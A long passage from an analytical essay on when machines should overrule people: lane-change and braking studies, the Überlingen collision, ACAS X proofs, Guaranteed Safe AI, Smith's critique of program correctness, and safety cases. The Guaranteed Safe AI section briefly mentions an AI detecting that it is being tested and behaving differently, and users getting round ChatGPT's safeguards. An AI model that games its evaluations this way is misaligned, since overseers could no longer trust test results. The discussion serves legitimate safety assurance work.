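Suppose, again only for illustration, that the computer detects 90 per cent of intended lane changes and 95 per cent of approaching cars, and that 70 per cent of drivers give way to a warning and 80 per cent to a stiff wheel. The warning then prevents about 60 per cent of the accidents, the stiff wheel 68 per cent and hard protection 86 per cent. Hard protection prevents the most for the same reason that automatic braking did.

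When the lane is clear, all three systems make the same mistake equally often, but the effect on the driver differs. A false warning is annoying, a stiff wheel takes some extra effort, and hard protection blocks a safe lane change without letting the driver override it. Inagaki and Sheridan add that these mistakes are hard to eliminate. Drivers differ in skill and in how much risk they see in the same gap, so no single threshold will suit them all, and engineers tend to prefer false alarms to missed dangers.

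Inagaki and Itoh (2006), in *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring*, tested a warning and automatic action in a driving simulator. Ten students drove along a motorway at about 80 km/h while answering a spoken sum every three seconds, which was meant to make them less aware of the traffic. In one scenario, their lane closed while a fast car approached in their blind spot. In another, a car cut in front of them and braked. Each student faced each danger twice under each form of support, giving 20 encounters per condition.

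| Crashes in 20 encounters | No support | Warning | Automatic action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own lane closed, fast car in blind spot (car blocks the steering) | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Car cuts in and brakes (car brakes by itself) | 7 | 2 | 0 |

The students found automatic braking as acceptable as the warning. They thought the steering block was about as effective as the warning, but they accepted it less readily. Inagaki and Sheridan report the same pattern from the simulator work they cite. To explain it, they conjecture that people may be willing to let a machine do what they have failed to do, but reluctant to let it stop them from doing something they want to do.

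The conjecture is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin and partly contradictory. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007), in *Support by Warning or by Action*, found that drivers accepted the machine's intervention as long as it could not surprise them. Itoh and Inagaki's *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (2012) reported that hard protection prevented more collisions than soft protection and was as acceptable to drivers as the alternatives. Resistance to a steering block may therefore depend more on how a particular system behaves than on a settled attitude to being overruled.

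Drivers crashed three times with the steering block and once with the warning. The formulas predict the reverse, but a difference of two crashes means very little. A more serious limitation is that, as Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge, the experiments behind their acceptance findings assumed a computer that made no errors. Those drivers never experienced an emergency stop on an empty road, so their willingness to accept automatic braking gives a regulator little evidence of how people would feel after repeated false alarms.

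Under soft protection, the machine acts first but the human can override it, which seems like a compromise. However, a driver who misjudges the traffic may also misjudge the machine. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008), in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations*, found that mistaken reasoning under uncertainty could undo the benefit of soft protection. A driver may feel the wheel stiffen, see nothing in the mirror, conclude that the system is faulty and keep steering into a car in the blind spot.

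### Blame when there was no time to act

Besides citing reliability, Inagaki and Sheridan argue that it may be unwise to blame an operator merely because he formally held all the authority, if he had too little time to decide and act. This applies an old principle in ethics, usually put as "ought implies can". Under this principle, nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do, so nobody deserves blame for not doing it. If a driver needs 1.5 seconds to reach the brake, and only braking within one second would have prevented the crash, she did not fail in any duty by not braking in time.

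This is persuasive about blame unless she needed so long because she was reading a message. In that case, she can be at fault for reading it, even though she could do nothing by the time the car ahead braked.

Because the driver could not have prevented the crash, leaving the decision with her was useless. This alone does not justify giving the machine authority, since a machine that brakes for shadows might make matters worse. The argument also needs the reliability figures. With both, it is strong, because a designer who insists that the driver keep final authority in the last second is relying on someone who cannot avoid the crash when the car already has a system that can.

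The lane change is different because the driver can keep the car in its lane. She doesn't know the other car is there, though she could often have found out by looking over her shoulder. "Ought implies can" therefore supports hard protection much less than it supports automatic braking. In his 2008 paper, Inagaki draws a similar distinction between a machine's authority to act when a human cannot and its authority to prevent a human from doing what he wants. He sees no serious concern about the first but calls the second controversial.

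The same intuition lies behind the principle, mentioned earlier, by which designers of shared control match responsibility to authority and authority to ability:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Ability here includes having enough time as well as enough skill. Researchers on highly automated vehicles add *control*, meaning actual influence over what happens, and hold that whoever exercised more control should carry more responsibility. The symbols express only an ordering, because the principle gives no unit for comparing ability with authority.

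In the braking case, the principle supports temporarily transferring authority to the car. As the time left shrinks, the driver's ability to respond falls towards zero, and her authority and responsibility should fall with it. Designers have not always followed this principle. Engineers on a European research project let their car take over in an emergency but still let the driver override it, because the law then required it. They knew this left authority with a person who had no time to use it well.

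The ordering also makes it hard for a manufacturer to cite the principle when transferring authority to a machine and then refuse the responsibility that the principle transfers with it. A machine may be able to brake, and a regulator can authorize it to do so, but it cannot pay compensation or explain itself to a court. Its share of the responsibility therefore has to go to the people and companies behind it.

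### Überlingen and ACAS X

Aviation has already settled a dispute of this kind in the machine's favour. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane were flying at the same height on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the conflict less than a minute before the planes would meet and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's collision avoidance computer told its crew to climb, and the Boeing's told its crew to descend. The Boeing's pilots followed their computer but the Tupolev's pilots followed the controller, so both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

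The two computers had coordinated their instructions so that one plane would climb and the other descend. The controller's order would have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, but he did not know in time that its crew had instructions to descend. The rules at the time did not make it clear enough to every crew whether the computer or the controller took priority. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, later stated explicitly that pilots should follow the computer's instructions even if a controller tells them otherwise.

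This fits Inagaki and Sheridan's argument well. The machine has priority in the last seconds because its information is better then, while the controller keeps authority over the traffic the rest of the time. The computer's instruction overrides the controller's, but the pilots still fly the plane. The change also came in the profession whose members have the best claim to know more than the machine.

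However, one accident cannot show how reliable such a computer is, and engineers have since tried to prove properties of its successor, ACAS X. The United States Federal Aviation Administration developed this collision avoidance system, which advises pilots to climb or descend. Its core is a lookup table. According to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), the table divides a five-dimensional space of situations into more than 29 million regions. Verifying the system directly would mean checking at least half a trillion cases, which is infeasible.

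Researchers therefore proved a theorem about *safe regions*, which are sets of situations in which a given piece of advice keeps the aircraft apart. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the simplest version in this form, with L here standing for "the current advisory is in its safe region":

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

The part in square brackets describes what may happen, and the brackets mean "after every possible run". In each round, the system either issues a new advisory, which must pass the test L, or leaves the old one in force. The aircraft then accelerates and moves. The star allows any number of rounds. If the encounter begins with a safe advisory and some simple conditions in place, and every later advisory passes the test, there is never a collision.

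"Collision" is again a defined term. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) explains that the model surrounds an aircraft with a region shaped like an ice hockey puck, wider than it is tall, and treats the encounter as a two-dimensional side view. The original proof took hundreds of hours of human work, while the 2022 method automatically generates an explicit description of the safe region.

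The theorem covers any system whose advice always passes the test, but the ACAS X table did not always pass. Researchers compared safe regions with the advice in an early version of the system and found situations in which the two conflicted. Such a conflict would not necessarily lead to a crash. In the simplest model, L requires that an advisory stay safe without any further correction, so an advisory that fails may only need a follow-up. But the comparison identified particular situations for the developers to examine, which an accident rate, however low, could not have done.

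The proofs also depend on assumptions about the pilots, such as how quickly they react. The 2021 work improved on earlier models by letting the pilots of the two aircraft decide independently, which is closer to what happened at Überlingen. Even so, the proofs must assume that crews comply, because advice to climb does not help if the crew descends. The rule that pilots must follow the computer makes this assumption more likely to hold, and the computer deserves that priority partly because its advice is safe when crews obey it. This reasoning is not viciously circular, but the proof alone could not have justified the rule. Regulators also needed reason to believe that crews would comply once they were told to.

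### Guaranteed Safe AI

Emergency brakes and collision advisories each do one narrow job, and an engineer can list most of what might go wrong. Listing the possible failures is much harder for an AI system that writes software or gives medical advice. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to demonstrate the systems' safety to the standard expected of aircraft and nuclear power plants. Its co-authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

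The proposal requires three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world, including how uncertain the description is. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, ideally after collective deliberation about how much risk society will bear. A *verifier* produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The paper concerns safety in general, but its proposal amounts to requiring this guarantee before people delegate a consequential decision.

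Dalrymple and colleagues do not think that testing can show an advanced system to be reliable enough to be given authority. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A capable system might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently afterwards. Reliability figures like those Inagaki and Sheridan use hold only while future cases resemble past ones, and introducing powerful AI is itself likely to change the cases.

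For a self-driving car, the specification would be a ranked set of rules, and the world model would cover other road users, the weather and the behaviour of people. Monitors in the car would check during the journey whether the model's assumptions still hold, and switch to a simpler backup if they do not. The backup would have to meet a smaller set of core safety requirements under weaker assumptions. If the monitors detect the failure in time, this is better than having only a proof that no longer applies once an assumption fails.

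Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest specifying a set of things a person might do and requiring the guarantee to hold for all of them. In the earlier motorway example, the set would include drivers who respond after three seconds, after eleven, or never, so the guarantee could be proved only if the car could stop by itself. A larger set makes the guarantee more useful but harder to obtain, and the set would be very large for an AI system that talks to millions of people.

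One objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues first reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps, then the system should meet its specification with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Somebody has to justify the value of ε, and the guarantee weakens as n grows. With one chance in a million of error per second, the guarantee is about 99 per cent after 10,000 seconds (less than three hours) and 37 per cent after a million seconds (eleven and a half days).

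They also reply that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably must be operating in a world predictable enough to plan in, so accurate world models must be possible. That may be right, but it does not follow that human experts could read and audit such a model, and the paper concedes that accuracy and interpretability may conflict.

Their last reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is the most convincing of the three replies, since critics can find and dispute an explicit assumption. But some approaches need to assume more than others. Keeping a decision with a person who can change course later requires far less knowledge of the future than proving in advance that a machine will decide well. Making assumptions explicit is therefore a reason to prefer a guarantee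 to an unexamined hunch, but a weaker reason to delegate the decision to a machine at all.

The proposal covers tasks of very different difficulty. It is already possible in simple cases to translate a program into another language and prove that both versions do the same thing. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens would not need a complex specification. An AI system that diagnoses illness and recommends treatment would be much harder, because its world model would have to cover the human body and the factors that cause disease. Dalrymple has also directed a British government research programme, Safeguarded AI, built around the same three components. For general-purpose systems, the plan mainly describes what justified delegation would require, rather than anything a developer can now supply.

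### The machine's mistakes

Suppose one of the 990 needless brakings in the earlier illustration ends with a van hitting the car from behind and the van's driver badly hurt. The system may still prevent more injuries than it causes, and a regulator can reasonably cite this as grounds for approving it. But the van driver was not in any of the accidents it prevented. He will want to know why the car stopped on an empty road and who will pay for his treatment, and he can't learn either from the formulas. When people did all the braking, he could at least have asked the other driver. The main objection to resting authority on reliability is that a better average shows who is more likely to prevent accidents, but not who is responsible for the ones the machine causes.

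A defender of the view can reply that these are separate decisions and that society often makes them separately. Health authorities recommend vaccines knowing that a very few people will have a serious reaction, and many countries run compensation schemes for those people. It would be wrong to withhold a vaccine, or an emergency brake, until everyone agreed on whom to blame for each injury.

People can still answer for the computer's decision to brake. Engineers chose the threshold at which it treats a situation as unsafe, accepting some needless braking in return for fewer missed dangers. Their company can explain that choice and compensate the van driver. Courts can also look beyond the person at the controls. After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company of negligent homicide. But publishing a low failure rate does not commit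 a company to explaining its choices or compensating anyone. A regulator that lets a car overrule its driver would have to impose those duties, and could do so as a condition of approval.

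## The view that no proof can take over human responsibility

A company that defends its braking threshold to an injured driver has to explain why it thought the threshold reasonable for real roads. Some writers on computing hold that no proof can replace that judgment, whether the company or anyone else has to make it. The fullest early statement of this view is Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), which he addressed to a physicians' congress on preventing nuclear war. At the time, the American Defense Department was spending millions of dollars on program verification, and planners were proposing systems that would decide within seconds whether to launch missiles. Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher at Xerox and Stanford, argued that people could not sleep more easily even if somebody proved all of these programs correct.

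### The moon over Thule

On 5 October 1960, the early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat did not believe the report because the system was new, international tension was fairly low, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had picked up the rising moon, whose reflection the designers had not predicted.

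Smith traces the failure to a step that comes before any programming, when designers choose which features of the world the system will represent and leave out the rest. Some traffic lights, for example, detect cars with metal detectors under the road, and a bicycle may contain too little iron to trigger them. He once saw a tractor caught halfway across a junction when the lights changed, because it moved more slowly than the designers had assumed. Designers cannot avoid all such omissions, since nobody could compute or even think about a situation without ignoring most of it. But the lights still control real traffic, including vehicles that don't fit the designers' assumptions.

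Smith therefore distinguishes a program's relationship to the model its designers had in mind from that model's relationship to the world. Mathematics can describe the first precisely, but he says that nobody has a theory of the second. A correctness proof concerns only the first. At Thule, the program conformed to its model, but the model was too simple. If engineers had written a formal specification in the same terms and proved that the program met it, they would still have had no reason to consider the moon.

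Simulation has the same weakness, because engineers build the simulated world from a model too. They could have run thousands of simulated attacks at Thule without a false alarm if the simulation had left out the moon.

### A proved program that factors 14 into 1 and 14

Smith defines a proof of correctness as a proof that any system obeying the program will satisfy the specification. Suppose a programmer wants to split whole numbers into factors. Her specification is

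given C, produce A and B such that A × B = C

She writes a program that tries pairs of numbers until it finds one that works, and proves that it meets the specification. Then she enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, and the program returns 1 and 14. The proof is correct, because 1 × 14 is 14. The program will give an equally useless answer, 1 and C, for every number C she tries.

She amends the specification so that neither A nor B may be 1. A new program, also proved correct, could now return −1 and −14, whose product is 14. She could go further than Smith's example does and require both factors to be greater than 1. This excludes the useless answers, but now no program can satisfy the specification for 13, because 13 is prime. She has to decide what the program should do with prime numbers, which she did not have to do under her first specification.

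Smith grants that trying to prove a program correct is very useful, because it forces people to state their model explicitly and they often find errors in the process. But he objects to the word "correct". The program and the specification are both formal descriptions that people write and can get wrong, and the proof shows that the two agree. He wants computer scientists to call this agreement "relative consistency".

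Factoring is an easy case, because the programmer can eventually say exactly what she wants. Smith's harder example is a contract for a refrigerator that must keep its interior between 3 and 6 degrees. Read literally, a cold plastic bag might satisfy the contract, and a good refrigerator would violate it if a customer ran a toaster inside. Buyers and sellers manage because they share a lot of common sense about what refrigerators are for. The United Nations rule against causing "reasonably foreseeable" collisions depends on the same kind of shared understanding.

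Designers can prove less about what the whole system will do if they let people intervene, but if they shut people out, nobody can correct the system by pointing out that Khrushchev is in New York. A common solution, as in the motorway example, is to make the proof depend on an assumption about the operator. Smith thinks this pushes designers towards specifying the machine's internal actions, such as raising the voltage on a line, instead of the result that matters, which is that it launches a missile only if the attack is real.

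### Asking people to be reliable

So far the argument is technical, and an engineer could accept it merely as a reason to build better models.

In his ethical argument, Smith writes that "correctness and responsibility don't coincide". He imagines a family sending a soldier to war and telling him to obey his commander, help his fellow soldiers and honour his country. Nobody supposes that these instructions cover everything. If the soldier murders civilians under orders, a court-martial can punish him even though he obeyed his commander. Smith argues that we expect people to be reliable rather than correct in the sense that programmers expect of software, and that we depend on their judgment and sense of responsibility when their instructions do not fit the situation.

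Smith does not conclude that people should make all the important decisions, because people also reason with partial models. A person who had to decide within seconds whether to destroy Europe should worry us for much the same reasons as a computer would, since neither would have time to find out what the model had left out. He suggests that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down.

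Smith's view is unusual in the debate about authority. Inagaki and Sheridan assumed that only a second remained before a collision and asked whether the driver or the car should control the brakes. A designer who followed Smith would first ask how to give the driver more time, perhaps by making the car keep a longer gap. The car would still need emergency braking, because another driver can always cut in, but it would use it less often.

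Smith also considers building responsibility into the computers themselves. He does not rule it out, but he points out that nobody knows what makes people responsible, and that even a responsible machine would sometimes be wrong. He adds that artificial intelligence is as far from this goal as mosquitoes are from flying to the moon. That comparison is now out of date, because machines can supply some of the common sense that specifications omit. For example, a current chatbot asked to factor 14 will normally answer 2 and 7 without being told to leave out 1. However, engineers can prove very little about how such a system will behave in general, so for now the machines that come closest to judgment have the weakest proofs.

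### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had attacked verification on different grounds six years before Smith, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another, find simpler versions and use the result in their own work. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and eleven years passed before another mathematician, Percy Heawood, found a fatal flaw by reading it rather than through a formal derivation.

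De Millo and colleagues thought that program verifications get no such scrutiny because they are too long and too dull. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and returns to find 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED". Nobody will ever read the proof, and the programmer does not know the limits within which his program will work or what will happen when it exceeds them.

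A proof may even lead an engineer to build a worse system. De Millo and colleagues cite the designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, who made no special provision for handling errors because they expected people to verify every Euclid program. De Millo and colleagues call this the Titanic effect: the more firmly designers believe that a system cannot fail, the more severe its failure will be. In the motorway example, an engineer who has a proof that the driver always takes over in time may see no need for a car that can stop itself.

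They also make a logical point close to Smith's. People's wishes for a program are informal and the program is formal, so somebody has to take an informal step from one to the other, and no formal proof can cover that step.

### Programs as physical causes

The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988), claiming that a complete guarantee of a program's performance is impossible even in theory. Logicians can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract structure. But a program running on a computer causes physical events, and people can know about physical causes only through experience. Experience never gives certainty, so no theorem can guarantee, for example, that a chip will not overheat.

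Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, had invited this attack by calling programming an exact science. But he had also written that proofs of the program, the compiler and the hardware design would give a confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics", which already admits that chips can fail. *Can Programs Be Verified?* (2007), a bibliography of the dispute, quotes this passage at the start. In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), an angry letter to the journal that published Fetzer's article, ten computer scientists replied that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. If they were right, few people held the view that Fetzer had refuted.

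*Program and Code* (2022) starts from the idea that a program is both a formal object with an exact meaning and, once someone connects it to sensors and motors, something that acts on the world. Other mathematical structures, such as equations, need something else to bring about their physical effects. This dual nature makes proofs about programs useful, because if the hardware follows the formal rules faithfully, as it nearly always does, whatever an engineer proves about the formal object also holds for the running machine.

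In practice, Fetzer (1990) accepted relying on formal assessment alone when a system's mistakes would be minor, as in a Nintendo game, but wrote that people must also test the system when mistakes would be serious, as in radiation therapy.

### Accidents that begin in the requirements

Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, was one of the ten who signed the letter against Fetzer. Yet her work on accidents provides some of the best evidence for Smith's point. She has argued for decades that most serious accidents involving software begin with flawed requirements, which the software follows correctly.

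The loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 is a good example. The spacecraft had sensors in its legs to detect the ground, so that its software could shut down the engines on touchdown. Investigators concluded that the legs had probably jolted the sensors when they unfolded, high above the surface. The software stored this false signal and switched the engines off when it began to use the sensor readings, about 40 metres up. The programmers' requirements did not mention that unfolding the legs could produce such a signal. A proof that the code met those requirements would not have prevented the crash.

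The programmers needed to know something about the legs that they would not have learned from a proof of their code. The length of the proof was not the obstacle, because the missing requirement concerned a small piece of software.

### Verification as applied mathematics

In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Barwise replied to Fetzer that all applied mathematics has this problem. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge proves something about a model of the bridge, and the result is useful only as far as the model fits. People go wrong only when they treat the model as the thing itself, a mistake Barwise calls the Fallacy of Identification. He found it on both sides of the debate. He added that models of computers fit better than most because people built the machines and know how they work. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) reports a similar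 comparison by Rival and Yi, in which program analysis does for software what Newtonian mechanics does for machines and buildings.

This is a convincing defence of proofs about programs, but Barwise was much less confident about whole systems. He distinguished *program correctness*, which means that a machine carries out the intended algorithm, from *computer system correctness*, which means that it does the intended job in its actual surroundings. Proving the latter would require a reliable model of those surroundings, including the users. The model might have to cover what users believe about the program, what they want from it and how well they handle a mouse. Barwise, who cites Smith here, thought the solar system was easy to model by comparison.

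A reader, Richard Dudley, complained that Barwise had misquoted Hoare. Hoare had written that the consequences of running a program "in any given environment" can be deduced from its text, and Barwise had left those words out. Barwise answered that "environment" could mean either the real surroundings or a mathematical description of them. The distinction matters in the motorway example because a rule in the model that the driver takes the wheel within ten seconds does not ensure that he actually does.

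In *Limiting Program Verification*, Ladkin (1996) agreed with Smith that a machine for dispensing drugs needs a simplified model of the patient, much as a wind tunnel needs a scale model of an aircraft, but he denied that every description is such a model. The statement that his jacket is red, for example, is true even though it omits the jacket's size and pockets. A program that finds the largest number dividing two given whole numbers does not need a model of the numbers, so an engineer can prove that it does what people want, provided that the hardware works.

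Ladkin also borrowed an argument from the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley. Berkeley objected to the theory that people perceive only ideas of objects, because they could then never tell whether the ideas resembled the objects. Similarly, if engineers could know the world only through models, they could never discover that a model was wrong. But people did discover that the Thule model lacked a moon. Ladkin inferred that they must have some other access to the world and can sometimes put what they know directly into a specification.

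He is right that Smith generalises too far, but his exceptions are mainly mathematical programs and systems with very simple safety requirements. For drug dispensers and missile warnings, he accepts that nobody may be able to establish precisely whether the requirements match what people want. Most machines that have authority over people are of this second kind.

Ladkin has a more useful answer about operators. He would make the specification conditional on the operator following the manual, much as the motorway proof was conditional on the driver. He had formally specified parts of the Airbus A320 flight crew manual, and he saw no reason why a conditional statement about a crew should be less rigorous than one about a valve. Making sure that crews follow the manual is harder, as he admits, and logic does not help with it.

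### What machine-checked proofs changed

In 1979, De Millo and colleagues said that nobody had verified a single working system, and they predicted that a verifier would never report "VERIFIED" for a real program. Smith put the limit of verification at several hundred lines of code. Both statements are out of date. In 2009, Australian researchers completed a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of C code. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines, and Isabelle, the theorem prover that Rizaldi and Althoff used for their traffic rules, checked every step.

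Engineers can trust the result without reading all 200,000 lines if they trust the part of Isabelle that does the checking, which many people have examined and used for other work, and read the statement of what it proved. The social process that De Millo and colleagues described still takes place, but it now concerns the checker and the specification more than the proof. De Millo and Lipton have not changed their minds. According to *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021), a blog post about an online event where they defended their article, there was little debate because the moderator agreed with them.

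Compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a processor, provide a fairer test of whether proofs work. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported that they had fed large numbers of randomly generated programs to a range of C compilers and found errors in every one, including CompCert, which French researchers had largely proved correct. But in the part of CompCert covered by proofs, the Utah team found none of the mistranslations they had found in the other compilers. CompCert's errors were mostly in parts that nobody had verified. In one case, the formal description of the processor had omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction.

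The proofs had worked extremely well, and one of the remaining errors came from a mismatch between the model and the machine. Advances in proof have largely resolved the complaints about length and tedium. They have not resolved Smith's objection, because his factoring program is only a few lines long and its proof was never in doubt.

### From a doubtful model to human responsibility

The fact that a model may be wrong does not show that a proof cannot shift responsibility. Nautical charts may be wrong too, yet a captain who follows an up-to-date official chart and hits an uncharted rock is usually not to blame. If the surveyor was careless, the surveyor is to blame. Relying on fallible evidence can be a good excuse, so the view needs a further premise to explain why a proof is different. Smith suggests one about judgment without stating it in full.

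The full premise is that a person or thing can take over responsibility for a decision only if they can recognise when the instructions no longer fit the situation and act on that. A proof cannot do this, and neither can a machine that relies only on its proved program. The premise fits the false alarm of 1960 very well, because the people who rejected the alarm used facts that were not in the system.

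But the premise makes responsibility depend on abilities, which vary. A driver with one second left cannot recognise that anything is wrong with the model, so the premise gives no reason to hold her responsible. It gives a reason to hold responsible the designers and regulators who had months to think about the model. The premise would also no longer exclude machines if they became better than people at noticing when their own models had failed, a possibility that Smith leaves open.

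A stronger premise is that responsibility means answerability. On this account, others can ask the person responsible for a decision to justify it, and that person can owe them compensation or a change of conduct. A proof is something a person offers as a justification, so it cannot be the party that gives one. This would hold even if the model were perfect. If the designers at Thule had included the moon, somebody would still have had to decide how far to trust the system's warnings, and others could have asked that person why.

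This view defines responsibility as something that only people and their organisations can have, so one could object that it settles the matter by definition. That is partly true, but the definition follows what injured people ask for. They want someone to explain what happened and put it right, and a theorem cannot do either.

The answerability premise shows that somebody must answer, which is a narrower conclusion than its defenders sometimes draw. It does not show that this must be the same person as before the proof. Ladkin describes a specification of the form "either the hardware has failed or the system does P", where P is whatever people require of the system. If engineers have proved that the software does its part and the system still does not do P, the proof has changed who has to deal with the failure. The owner should call a hardware engineer, because the programmers would have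 nothing to fix.

Suppose, to adapt Smith's example of drug treatment, that a hospital machine sets doses by body weight, and its programmers prove that it never exceeds the specified dose per kilogram. A patient with failing kidneys clears the drug slowly, and it builds up until it poisons him. The programmers can reasonably say that they did their job. Whoever decided that weight was enough to set the dose has to explain why. If the hospital used the machine on patients it wasn't designed for, it has to explain that decision too. A nurse who had seen the kidney results and had time to stop the machine has to explain not doing so, but a nurse who had no access to the results does not.

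A proof can therefore excuse particular people, but it can't excuse everyone. Smith's view is easy to misuse against the people it should protect. For example, a manufacturer could agree that responsibility always stays with a human being and then assign it to the driver, who had one second to act.

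## The view that proof counts only inside an argument someone answers for

A regulator can make that move harder by requiring the manufacturer to write an assurance case before the car goes on sale, setting out everything it is relying on and who answers for each part. Engineers call this a *safety case* when it concerns safety. A manufacturer that relies on drivers to respond within one second then has to show that they can. People who favour this approach accept that a proof is evidence, and often very good evidence, but they hold that it cannot support a decision about authority or responsibility until someone has given evidence for its assumptions and put their name to the whole argument.

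Safety cases are older than the debate about autonomous machines. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain formally introduced them for its nuclear industry in 1965. Offshore oil companies had to write them after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and the car industry's functional safety standard now requires them too. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) stresses that an assurance case gives reasons that later evidence can defeat, which distinguishes it from a theorem.

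Safety engineers can accept Smith's point that a proof applies only to the model, because they can find out whether a particular model is good enough without a general theory of models. They can time real drivers and test real brakes. Guaranteed Safe AI also makes developers state their assumptions, and an assurance case requires someone to defend each one.

### An assurance case for the motorway car

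The manufacturer of the car that hands control back to the driver at roadworks might add a function that stops the car if the driver does not respond. A better top claim than "the car is safe" would be that, on the motorways where the manufacturer allows its use, the car will have at most one collision per 50,000 approaches to roadworks. "The car is safe" is too vague to support or attack. The engineers then divide the top claim into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for someone to check the evidence for it.

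| Claim | Evidence | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects the roadworks and sends the request at least twelve seconds before it arrives | Recordings of real roadworks by day, at night and in rain | Head of sensing |
| If the driver responds within ten seconds, the model never reaches a collision | The model checker's search of all thirteen configurations | Head of verification |
| The model matches the car in everything that matters for the handover | Timing tests on production cars, and a review by engineers who did not build the model | Chief systems engineer |
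| At least 99.8 per cent of drivers respond within ten seconds | A trial with drivers drawn at random from likely users | Head of driver research |
| If the driver does not respond, the car stops before the roadworks | A proof about the stopping software, and tests on wet roads with worn brakes | Head of braking |

A named director answers for the top claim and for the judgement that these five claims are enough to support it.

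The ten-second response was originally a rule in the model, and nobody had to defend it. It is now a claim about people, supported by a trial, and a researcher has to explain how she chose the drivers. The table is only a summary, and the full case also has to include the reasons each piece of evidence supports its claim. The trial shows how certain drivers behaved on certain days. She has to argue that they resemble the people who will use the car, and that knowing she was watching did not make them unusually alert. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published safety case for an AI system because it attaches evidence directly to a claim without explaining why the evidence supports it.

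Setting the argument out like this also helps a critic find what is missing. The table includes no claim that a driver who has taken the wheel is ready to drive. Someone who has just put down a book may be holding the wheel without having understood the traffic, yet in the model the car is safe from that moment. The director would have to add a claim about the driver's readiness, find evidence for it, and limit the car's authority to what the evidence covers, so if nobody had run the trial at night, the car should not drive itself at night.

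### How much a proof is worth

The director also has to combine proofs with failure rates, but a proof does not come with a probability. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to give it one by asking how likely it is that a program has no critical faults. They call such a program "perfect". It may have other defects, but it will never fail in the way the safety case is supposed to rule out, however long people use it.

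A valid proof makes a program more likely to be perfect but does not guarantee it, because the specification may be wrong. Suppose an assessor thinks that one in ten simple programs of a certain kind has a critical fault. She expects every faultless program to pass the proof, along with one in a hundred of the faulty ones, because the specification overlooks their fault. Out of 1,000 programs, 900 faultless ones and one faulty one pass, so the chance that a program has a critical fault falls from one in ten to one in 901 once it has passed. If the specification overlooked five faults in a hundred, the chance would be one in 181. These numbers are invented, but the value of any proof depends on the quality of its specification.

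Littlewood and Rushby's work grew out of a problem at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system ran about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much code was faultless, so the requirement was at most one failure in 1,000 *demands*, the occasions when the reactor needs to be shut down. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler, so someone might reasonably claim that its design had no faults.

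Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary systems, or channels, would be wrong for the same reason as with Mobileye's sensors. Suppose one demand in 100 is difficult, and each channel fails on a tenth of the difficult demands and none of the easy ones. Each channel then fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures were unrelated, both channels would fail together once in a million demands. But both fail only on the difficult demands, so they fail together on 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 of all demands, or one in 10,000.

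The calculation changes if one channel may be perfect. Let p_A be the probability that channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that channel B is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B cannot fail if it is perfect. Therefore

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

The two sides would be equal if an imperfect B failed every time A did, and Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that it does. The right-hand side can also be written as

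P(A fails | B is imperfect) · P(B is imperfect)

If the assessor already knows p_A, learning that B has a fault somewhere tells her nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The first factor is therefore just p_A, and

P(both fail) ≤ p_A · p_B

If A fails once in 10,000 demands and B has one chance in 1,000 of being imperfect, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most one in ten million.

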